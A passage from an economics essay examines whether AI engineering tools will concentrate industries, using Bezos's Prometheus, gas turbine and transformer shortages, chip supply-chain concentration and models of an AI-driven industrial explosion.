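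Across the US private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, with particularly large increases in manufacturing and a few other sectors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that spend heavily on IT grow, mainly in sales and less in staff, and that large software investments tend to precede gains in market share.

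These results fit the predictions, but they come from older technology, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not show what more powerful AI will do. Shops are also easier to run from a distance than foundries, because a till records most of what a head office needs to know about a day's sales, while a foundry's own staff may not know why a batch of blades failed. The Mrs. Fields case shows a loss of local autonomy, which can happen without any change in the number of cookie companies.

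The retail evidence is also about companies that use a technology, not those that supply it. Walmart gained control over its stores and a larger share of the market, and the companies that sold it computers and satellite equipment did not take over retailing. If manufacturing follows this example, AI will lead to larger manufacturers, and the AI providers will remain suppliers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several limits to centralisation. People still have better manual skills than AI and cope better with rare cases that have little data, and laws may require a licensed engineer to make certain decisions. Rare cases especially matter for a turbine because one unusual crack can destroy it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's advantages in manual skills and rare cases to shrink as AI improves.

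### Goldfarb's reply

AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that a franchise's head office has tacit knowledge too, especially about marketing and supply chains, and that the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. A café owner who could get the head office's skills from an AI model might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but expect coordination to favour the centre wherever local units depend heavily on each other.

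Established turbine makers hold much of the industry's most valuable knowledge, in the form of design rules and decades of service records. A foundry that could draw on similar knowledge through an AI model might design its own blades instead of casting other companies' designs. AI could therefore weaken the turbine maker's position as easily as the foundry's, depending on which of them lets an AI provider learn from its records.

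Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, already give millions of small sellers tools for logistics, payments and analysis. These examples show that many small firms can survive alongside a large platform, but not that they keep the gains. Amazon, for example, sets the fees that sellers on its marketplace pay, even though they choose what to sell. Manufacturing could develop in the same way, with many independent manufacturers all paying the same AI provider.

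Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did. By late 2024, 40 percent of US adults under 65 were using generative AI. He writes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access to more powerful AI would be narrower, and that competing and open models would limit the providers' power. This is persuasive for general-purpose models, but private test data could be a reason for narrower access to engineering models. Widespread use also doesn't require many suppliers. For example, billions of people use search engines, but only a few companies run them.

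Both sides discuss Sam Altman's prediction of one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat it as an example of centralisation, and Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. A thousand such companies in one industry would make it less concentrated, but one that replaced all its competitors would be a monopoly.

### What Prometheus's founders say

Prometheus is the clearest attempt to build one AI system for engineering in general. Bezos says he invested in it in late 2024 and later decided to help run it, his first chief executive job since he left that post at Amazon in 2021. In May 2026, he said its product would be "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design (GeekWire, 2026), correcting an interviewer who had described the company as a robotics business.

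In June, Bezos and Bajaj announced that Prometheus had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. The investors include JPMorgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*. Bezos was the largest backer of an earlier round of $6.2 billion. The company had about 150 employees at the time. The valuation shows that investors expect Prometheus to be very successful, but the company could justify it without taking over engineering. At twenty times annual profit, the valuation corresponds to a profit of about $2 billion a year, while Bajaj puts the world's physical economy at $70 trillion.

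The founders call their goal an "artificial general engineer", meaning a set of tools that covers everything from the first design to manufacturing. Bezos told Axios that making the same jet engine with 10 percent more thrust could take a manufacturer ten years, and that the tools should make such work at least ten times faster. He told CNBC that "the engineer is the customer". One of his examples was ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips, which could use the tools to develop its next machine sooner. ASML would still decide what to build and then build it, so in this example the AI company supplies tools to the manufacturer rather than replacing it.

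However, the founders' account of their data fits the takeover view better. Bezos says an engineering model needs data that is hard to get and isn't on the internet. Prometheus creates most of its data itself and gets some by working with manufacturers. The founders declined to name those manufacturers in an interview with Hoffman (2026), *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*. Bezos also says both the data and the computing are expensive. Few competitors could raise as much money, and fewer still could also persuade manufacturers to cooperate. When Hoffman asked whether the data was proprietary, Bezos replied that the work was so difficult that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats".

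Prometheus has no publicly available product. 宇航猿 (2026) reports in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* that by November Prometheus had about 250 employees, and Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, was privately testing Prometheus's tools on two projects. Bezos said that month that the tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours.

### The reported plan to buy manufacturers

Press reports describe a much larger plan than the founders do. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Prometheus was seeking tens of billions of dollars to buy companies that AI had disrupted and use its own technology to make them more profitable, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that Bezos was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund to buy manufacturers. Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100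 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) adds that the story drew on investor documents and people familiar with the talks, and that Bezos had travelled to the Middle East and Singapore to raise money.

Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) compares the fund to a private equity "rollup", in which an investor buys many companies in an industry and runs them all with the same new methods. Its sources did not say whether the fund would belong to Prometheus, or whether Prometheus would supply the companies exclusively. Hoffman reports that the plan also includes building new competitors to existing industrial companies. According to Axios' June article, the companies the fund bought would feed data into Prometheus.

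The founders have confirmed only a small part of this. Bezos told CNBC that "we may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from the technology, and then help them improve their manufacturing. He said the plan was still in progress and that he was not sure he would call it a private equity approach. Neither founder would discuss the larger fund with Hoffman or Axios. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Such A Funny Idea* that an interviewer asked Bezos in November whether he would combine Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, and he said "I don't see that right now".

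Buying manufacturers would solve the data problem, since an owner doesn't need permission to use a factory's records. It might also bring in more money than selling tools. Suppose AI could save a foundry $50 million a year, but competition between AI providers keeps the fee for the tools at $5 million. A provider that owned the foundry could keep the whole saving. But if rival foundries can buy equally good tools, they will cut their costs and then their prices, and most of the saving will go to customers. The plan is therefore most profitable if Prometheus keeps its best tools for its own companies, or if those companies have something that rivals can't easily reproduce.

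### Tools, designs or factories

Sacra, an investment research firm, expects Prometheus to earn money from software fees, from integrating its tools into customers' engineering work and from owning industrial companies. An AI provider could also develop finished designs and license them to manufacturers, although Bezos and Bajaj talk about tools and buying companies. Selling tools, licensing designs and owning manufacturers affect the number of independent firms differently. The table starts with ten turbine makers of equal size that each design their own machines, so the Herfindahl index is 1,000 for both design and manufacturing.

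| What the AI provider does | Other companies making turbines | Index for designing | Index for making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells tools to all ten makers | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Licenses one design to all ten makers | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Buys four makers and merges them | 6 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Buys one maker, withholds its tools from the rest and reaches half the market | 9 | about 2,800 | about 2,800 |

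When an AI provider sells engineering tools to manufacturers, the number of manufacturers doesn't change at first. Each manufacturer still chooses its own designs, and cheaper engineering may bring in new companies, which would lower concentration among manufacturers. The provider could still become the only seller of good tools and charge high prices for them. That would shift income from turbine makers to the provider without reducing the number of turbine makers.

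With licensed designs, the makers remain separate companies but sell the same turbine. They can compete only on price, delivery and service, so they will find it harder to earn more than an ordinary profit. The provider decides how many licences to grant. It might license all ten makers to get the lowest production cost, or only one in each region. A shared design would save on testing, which is expensive for turbines, because one prototype could serve all ten makers. But any flaw would affect all their machines, so power companies might insist on a second design.

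Owning manufacturers directly reduces the number of independent firms, but the effect depends on which ones the provider buys. Buying one company in each industry does not by itself make any market more concentrated. If the provider then withholds its tools from competitors, an industry can become more concentrated than if the provider had merged four of the companies in it, as the last row shows. Building a competitor from scratch would at first add a firm to the market.

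A fund of $100 billion is small next to the $70 trillion physical economy, but it could still have a large effect on a narrow market, such as one where five foundries cast all the blades for large turbines. If the foundries were equal in size and the fund bought and merged two of them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise from 2,000 to 2,800. Competition authorities could block such a merger. They may find it harder to object if the fund buys only one foundry and supplies it with better software.

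Owning a manufacturer also makes it harder for an AI provider to sell tools to that manufacturer's rivals. A turbine maker, for example, will hesitate to send its test results to a provider that owns a competitor. By buying one company, the provider could lose the others as customers and sources of data. Ownership makes more sense if one company's records are enough to train the model, but a provider that needs records from the whole industry is better off selling tools. A promise to keep the two businesses separate might reassure some customers, but they would find it hard to check what the model had learned from their data.

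### The founders' answer: more inventors and more jobs

Bezos and Bajaj expect their tools to enable more people to invent things. Bezos told CNBC that 99.9 percent of people's ideas for new products never leave their heads because they are too hard to carry out. Bajaj said that invention is what really creates jobs, and that there will be more work in engineering and manufacturing. At a conference in Paris in June, Bezos said AI would create a labour shortage (Gioino, 2026, *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*). Gioino notes that technology companies had already cut more than 115,000 jobs in 2026 by the end of May. Those cuts are weak evidence about engineers in manufacturing, who may never have used an AI design tool.

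Bezos gave Hoffman the example of a project that now takes 100 engineers ten years and, with AI, would take ten engineers one year. The work would fall from 1,000 engineer-years to 10, so the world would need a hundred times as many projects to employ the same number of engineers. Such an increase is hard to imagine for large gas turbines, where a few good designs can supply the whole market, but easier to imagine for new kinds of products, which Hoffman considers the more important effect of cheap design.

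Bezos also argues that the benefits of invention inevitably spread. He compares AI tools to the plough, penicillin and the iPhone, which "doesn't get reserved for just a few people". The iPhone did spread widely, but Apple still became one of the most valuable companies in the world by selling it. By contrast, any competent smith could make a plough without paying its inventor. An engineering model that only Prometheus can supply would be more like the iPhone than the plough.

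More inventors would not necessarily lead to more manufacturers. An engineer with a new design could start a company, sell the design or take it to an existing manufacturer. An engineer with a new turbine design would probably have to go to an established maker, because a foundry and a test stand are so expensive.

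## The view that a few equipment makers gain the most

People who hold a third view expect the biggest gains from AI to go to the established makers that own the foundries and test stands. They agree that cheap design makes physical production more valuable, but think most of the gain will go to markets that a few firms already dominate, such as large gas turbines and advanced chips.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the income from scarce computing flows to Nvidia, to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and to the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In energy, the obvious candidates for similar gains are the makers of large turbines and transformers. In both cases the gain lasts only while supply stays short, so the view depends on how fast these companies and their potential rivals add capacity.

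### Supply in the short run and the long run

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. When demand grows, the price rises until the two responses close the gap:

price rise = growth in demand / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

This approximation works best for small changes. Suppose demand for turbines rises by 30 percent. Factories can hardly produce more within a year or two, so the supply elasticity might be 0.2. Buyers who need power have few alternatives, so the demand elasticity might be 0.5. The price then rises by about 43 percent (30/0.7), and output by only 9 percent. Once new plants open, the supply elasticity might be 2. The price is then 12 percent (30/2.5) higher than before the boom, and output is 24 percent higher.

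If its costs didn't change, a maker that earned a profit of $10 million on $100 million of turbines before the boom would earn $53 million on the same turbines at the short-run price. Once capacity catches up and the price falls to its long-run level, the profit would be $22 million, and nearly three quarters of the gain would be gone.

The number of firms doesn't appear in the formula, and prices can rise sharply even in markets with many producers. The price of copper rose from about $6,175 a tonne in 2020 to $13,070 in the first half of 2026, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, although copper is mined in many countries. Concentration matters because it affects how quickly supply grows.

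For example, suppose three equal makers each sell 30 turbines a year at $100 million apiece. One of them adds three turbines, and the others don't change their output. Total supply rises by 3.3 percent, so the price falls by 6.7 percent, to about $93 million. The maker's sales rise from $3,000 million to $3,080 million, so the three extra turbines bring in only $27 million each, probably much less than they cost to build. A newcomer that sold the same three turbines would receive $280 million, because it has no existing sales to lose. Established makers therefore have less reason to expand than outsiders do, even if they never discuss it. However, a maker gains nothing by holding back if a rival would supply the extra turbines instead.

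### Large gas turbines

BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 manufacturers with 44 assembly plants. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about 66 percent of the capacity. If the three had equal shares, they would contribute 1,452 points to the Herfindahl index. The actual index is higher because their shares are unequal, and it is higher still for the largest turbines, which few of the other 23 companies build.

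Orders now exceed this capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put global orders at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract at the end of September, including paid reservations for production slots, up from 62 a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). The table combines GE Vernova's latest figure with those that Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi gave in August, as reported in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). It also draws on an interview in *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026).

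| Maker | Gas turbines under contract | Delivery of new orders | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW | Around 2031 | From 20 to 30 GW a year by 2030, if orders justify it |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | In about three years | 15 more medium-sized turbines a year, after adding about 30 since 2025 |
| Mitsubishi | 32 to 35 GW | Order books full through 2030 | Double the 2024 level |

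At its current rate of 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova has contracts for six years of work. Buyers pay to keep a place in the queue. GridLab (2026) describes a $25 million reservation fee that two Kentucky utilities had to pay GE Vernova for a turbine they need by 2030.

Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level. Buyers keep ordering partly because the turbine accounts for only 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which also generates power from the turbine's waste heat. A 43 percent rise in the turbine price therefore adds 9 to 13 percent to the cost of the plant. Other costs have risen too. Utility filings show that building a US gas plant cost 66 percent more in 2025 than in 2023, according to *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says* (Marshall, 2026).

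The makers' profits have followed. GE Vernova's adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation rose from 8.1 percent of sales in the third quarter of 2025 to 15.4 percent a year later. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reported that Siemens Energy's profit margin, which the company calculates differently, more than doubled to 12.4 percent in its 2026 financial year. Both figures cover the whole company, including wind turbines and grid equipment. They also lag behind the market, because a turbine delivered today was ordered years ago. Profits could therefore keep rising for several years after new orders slow.

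### Transformers and their parts

Power transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near the user. Companies such as Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Hyundai Electric make the large ones, as do several Chinese manufacturers, so buyers have more choice than they do for large turbines. But transformers have become scarce. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, published in early 2025, found that waiting times had almost doubled since 2021. Large transformers took up to four years to arrive, and prices were about 75 percent above their 2019 level, according to Industrial News' *Increasing infrastructure needs impacting transmission grid development*.

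The shortage has eased only in places. In May, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) said that equipment in some markets was still two to three years behind schedule and that new capacity was uneven. It forecast that the world would spend more than $650 billion on grids in 2026, twice as much as in 2020.

The scarcest item may be a part rather than the finished machine. In October, GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, one of its suppliers, which makes bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry high-voltage current through a transformer's casing. GE Vernova expects Trench's adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation to reach 36 percent of sales in 2028, more than double GE Vernova's own current margin. Turbine makers also depend on specialised suppliers, especially for single-crystal blades and large forgings, and those suppliers may take some of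 the gain.

The purchase would leave the number of transformer makers unchanged, but any rival that buys bushings from Trench would then depend on a competitor for them. Trench's chief executive says the company will serve all existing and future customers. Regulators still have to approve the deal, which GE Vernova hopes to complete in late 2027.

### Chips, memory and minerals

Akimitsu calculates the Herfindahl index for each step in supplying AI, using figures available in July 2026.

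| Step | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Largest provider has 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three have 63% | 1,410 |
| Software for designing chips | Top three have 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have 100% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML has 100% | about 10,000 |

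Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply upstream, and that public debate focuses on AI models, where concentration is lowest. The figures for chip production support the first claim well. The figure for models is weaker evidence because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models and attracts those who like to switch between them. If three providers have 88 percent of direct use by US companies, as the World Economic Forum reported, they alone contribute at least 2,580 to the index.

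Computing also shows that scarcity doesn't always lead to the highest possible price. AI chips took 9 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection of 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027. Yet TSMC and Nvidia ration their products and set contract prices far below what the scarcest computing is worth to buyers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain the low prices as an investment in a larger market that will bring in more revenue later. In the meantime, part of the gain goes to customers with long contracts. A customer that pays $100 for capacity worth $150 keeps the other $50, while a newcomer without a contract may get no capacity.

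For minerals, Akimitsu counts countries instead of companies. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt, processes 90 percent of its rare earths and produces 99 percent of its primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. The index for gallium is 9,804, but it would be the same whether China had one gallium producer or fifty. It therefore measures the Chinese government's power over other countries rather than any one producer's power over its customers.

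A supplier at a chokepoint, a step that buyers can't avoid, can charge more or withhold supply. Akimitsu points out that a price rise affects the cost of the final product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip 0.1 percent more expensive, while a ban can stop production. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu therefore sees the loss of supply as the real threat. But a tiny cost share also means that a supplier could multiply its price without losing many buyers, so price can still greatly affect who earns the money.

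Akimitsu also finds that mineral processing is more concentrated than mining. For rare earths, the index rises from 5,054 for mining to 8,100 for processing. Concentration in processing could fall over time because other countries could build refineries, but they can't create mineral deposits.

### More capacity, but few new firms

One objection to the third view is that high prices attract investment, as they have in turbines. BloombergNEF expects the announced expansions to raise annual capacity by more than half, to 102 gigawatts, by 2030. S&P Global expects an increase of roughly 30 percent. According to Manufacturing Dive, the investment bank Jefferies has written that turbines are "increasingly not the primary bottleneck" for data centres and other large users that need power.

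However, most of the new capacity will belong to the same three companies. BloombergNEF attributes 28 of the 35 new gigawatts to them, almost all at existing plants, and expects their combined share to rise from 66 to about 70 percent. Smaller makers are also growing. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is more than doubling its capacity because of US orders, and Caterpillar's Solar Turbines is expanding its own by almost 80 percent. But neither is new to the business. Doosan began developing its own large turbine in 2013, long before the current boom, which suggests how early a newcomer has to start.

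Established makers can also expand far more cheaply than anyone else. GE Vernova is spending $160 million to raise production from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80, according to Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the moment*. That is $5 million to $8 million for each turbine added to its yearly capacity. At $600 per kilowatt, a 400-megawatt turbine sells for $240 million. A newcomer that had to pay $2 billion for a foundry, a test stand and approval could hardly add capacity at so low a cost.

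The makers could expand cheaply, and the main reason they give for not expanding faster is the last boom. US gas turbine orders reached 66 gigawatts in 2000 but later fell, and they stayed between zero and 11 gigawatts a year through 2023, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Plants closed and some companies went bankrupt. GridLab notes that as recently as 2022, forecasters expected turbine prices to fall by 5 to 10 percent. Memory makers also cut production and lost billions of dollars when prices collapsed in 2023.

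GE Vernova's expansion to 30 gigawatts depends on firm future orders, an analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said doubling capacity doesn't mean the company will immediately try to book twice as many orders. Growth is also limited by shortages of specialised labour and of parts for the turbine's hot section, according to Wood Mackenzie, quoted in Utility Dive. A maker that can't get more blades can't raise its output by building a new assembly hall.

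The turbine makers have enough money to expand production further. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to its shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, and in October its board doubled its share buyback limit to $20 billion. Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion in additional buybacks. These sums are many times the cost of GE Vernova's factory expansion. They fit the theory that the makers are limiting supply to keep prices high, but a company that feared another collapse, or couldn't get enough castings, would also return the cash. Each turbine also brings in decades of service income, which gives a maker a reason to sell more even at a lower price.

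Whether supply catches up depends mostly on demand. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Even BloombergNEF's 102 gigawatts of capacity would then be too little. Thunder Said Energy, a research firm, forecasts demand of more than 100 gigawatts a year until 2035 and thinks factories could run at over 90 percent of capacity from 2028. BloombergNEF warns of a glut if AI needs less power, projects aren't ready to build, or batteries become a cheaper alternative. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine orders to peak in 2026.

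### What investors think of the boom

The first signs of a slowdown appeared in the autumn. GE Vernova's contracts grew by 16 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and by 6 in the third. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in October that orders and reservations had slowed, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. The company still expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by year-end.

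AI-related shares fell that autumn, including those of equipment makers. By mid-October, GE Vernova's shares were 21 percent below their June record, as Prior (2026) reported in *GE Vernova (NYSE: GEV) Secures Five Grid Equipment Reservations*. The company's order book was fuller than ever, so investors probably had doubts about the years after those orders are filled. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the first five years provide only about a third of the value of a steady stream of profits. The 21 percent fall could therefore mean that investors expect the same profits for five years and about 30 percent less after that.

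The share price alone can't show whether investors expect less demand or more supply, and a general fall in the market can lower the share price of a company whose prospects haven't changed. But forecasts of demand vary widely. S&P Global's analysts expect US data centres to use about 700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, up from around 100 now, but consider anything from 400 to more than 1,000 possible. Electrical Contractor cites a Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of the US data centres planned for 2026 will probably be delayed or cancelled. A turbine maker that builds a factory for the high forecast will have too much capacity if the low one proves right, as happened in the early 2000s.

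### Data centres or AI engineering?

Almost all the evidence for this view comes from the construction of data centres. S&P Global expects data centres to account for more than half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2035. Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers* reports that orders for gas-fired plants reached 130 gigawatts in 2025, the most in 25 years, and that the International Energy Agency considers US data centres a major reason. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that data centres and the United States had taken so much turbine capacity that many other customers postponed their decisions. Demand for turbines also comes from countries worried about energy security and from grids that need backup for wind and solar power.

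Turbine makers would have the same orders from the data-centre boom even if AI did no engineering. The boom shows that companies supplying the AI industry can earn a great deal, but it doesn't show that cheap engineering would bring them the same gains.

AI engineering could affect equipment makers in two opposite ways. If cheap design led to many more power plants and factories, demand for turbines, forgings and transformers would rise and the makers would gain as they do now. But AI might also help foundries waste fewer castings, or help engineers design turbines that need fewer scarce parts. In the short-run example, suppose AI engineering raises demand by 30 percent, but better methods let existing factories produce 20 percent more at the old price. The remaining gap is 10 percent, so the price rises by 14 percent instead of 43.

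So far there is little evidence of either effect on a large scale. GE Vernova lists AI-supported manufacturing as a possible benefit of buying Trench but gives no figure for it.

The boom provides indirect evidence about how a concentrated industry responds to a sudden rise in demand. Turbine makers are adding a lot of capacity, and the three largest are increasing their share. Most of the expansion is in machine tools, castings and trained crews for existing turbine designs, so cheaper design alone would probably have done little to speed it up.

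## Would robots end the scarcity of physical work?

Turbine makers are earning more because factories, castings and trained crews are scarce. The argument that cheap design makes physical firms more valuable depends on these shortages lasting. But if AI could run robots as well as it designs turbines, the robots could build and staff new foundries, and physical work might become as plentiful as design.

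To show what robots would change, the earlier example of design and building needs a third input, sites and materials, which covers land, ore, fuel and permission to use them. All three inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. AI first raises design to 100, and robots later raise building to 100.

| Case | Output | Design earns | Building earns | Sites and materials earn |
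|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cheap design | 1.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cheap design and building | 2.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.88 |

Building earns more than twice as much as before while only design is cheap, but almost nothing once robots make building cheap too. The case for physical firms could therefore hold for some years and then fail. A foundry is a very good investment if it stays scarce for 30 years, but it may never recover its cost if it stays scarce for only five.

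### Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast paths

Jones and Tonetti, whose weak-link model supports the case for physical firms, also simulated how fast machines might take over the remaining tasks. In the simulations, automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, and that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows.

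On the slow path, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. On the fast path, machines in every industry improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In a newer run that Jones presented in May, growth reaches 13 percent.

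On the model's fast path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Income can't actually become infinite; the result means that nothing left in the model limits growth. The February version put infinite income about two centuries away, even with full automation, according to a summary by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

If machines eventually do everything, their owners receive all the income. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, the machines' share of income eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that only the human tasks are scarce. On the slow path, nobody could tell these two futures apart for the next 75 years.

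The historical estimates are rough. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and classify which were automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation had spread only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, the estimated minimum gap between machines and people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

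Critics think automation arrives too late in the simulations. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and that the economy will grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that a low elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This forecast assumes that AI's rapid gains on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race run by a US military research agency showed that the technology could work.

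Another criticism is that a new idea in the simulations helps with every task, whereas in practice a shortage of blade castings makes research on casting especially profitable. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this point and adds that the model has no digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that speed each other up. In their model, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, but the two sides disagree about how fast it will spread in factories.

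### The industrial explosion

A company can build a second factory, but it has to staff it from a limited supply of workers. If robots could do the work, factories could produce their own workforce, and each year's robots could help build a larger number the next year. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research group Forethought, argues that this would make physical production grow far faster than it ever has.

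In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the transformation into three phases. In the first, people do the manual work while AI directs them. This alone could weaken established manufacturers, because a new foundry could hire inexperienced workers and give each one expert advice at every step. In the second phase, automated factories build copies of themselves, and in the third, machines assemble products atom by atom.

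Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling times. One reader of the Forethought study points out that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. This is weak evidence about factories, because fruit flies eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start from ore.

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder combines them with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, and calculates how quickly the industries could reproduce themselves if they reinvested everything. For example, if $100 billion of equipment could produce new equipment at a rate of $80 billion a year, after replacing what wore out, the total would double in about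 ten months.

Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year. This assumes that a robot costs $30,000. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, doubling would take just over two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would take 20 months. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder estimates that doubling would take four to eight months with better production methods.

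These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. An industrial explosion would therefore first make established equipment makers richer, much as the data-centre boom has.

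Binder accepts that oil would run short, since a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust the reserves. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. Energy also limits growth directly, because building power plants takes energy. If a solar farm needs a year to generate the energy used to build it, and all its output goes into building more solar farms, solar capacity can't double in less than about eight months. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* examines this payback time.

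Metals are a smaller constraint. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, as the richest ores ran out, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment, but this would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week. Construction delays are a bigger concern. Binder thinks robots could build a factory in three to six months, but mines and power stations now take years.

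Readers also doubted that the production of advanced chips could double every year. Binder, who had not investigated the question in detail, replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment needed, and that companies could make up for long lead times by starting more chip factories at once. If ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, expanded more slowly than everything else, its position would become even stronger.

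Limits on land are easy to ignore if industry doubles once or twice, but ten doublings would make industry about a thousand times larger. Jones argues that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may also adapt slowly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

Binder and the weak-link economists disagree most about tasks that robots can't do. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder argues, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can do the last one. With an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula for unlimited automation gives a gain of only 3.6 times. But that formula, unlike their full simulations, doesn't move freed workers to the remaining tasks. If 20 times as many people did those tasks, output would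 rise another 20-fold. The gain therefore depends on how easily people can learn the remaining work, which takes a day if the job is unloading lorries but years if an accountant has to become a turbine inspector.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than people for over half a century, but engineers have had to program every motion, so the arms suit work that repeats exactly, such as welding car bodies. To end the scarcity of physical work, robots would have to cope with parts in unexpected positions. Companies are now testing whether humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, can do this.

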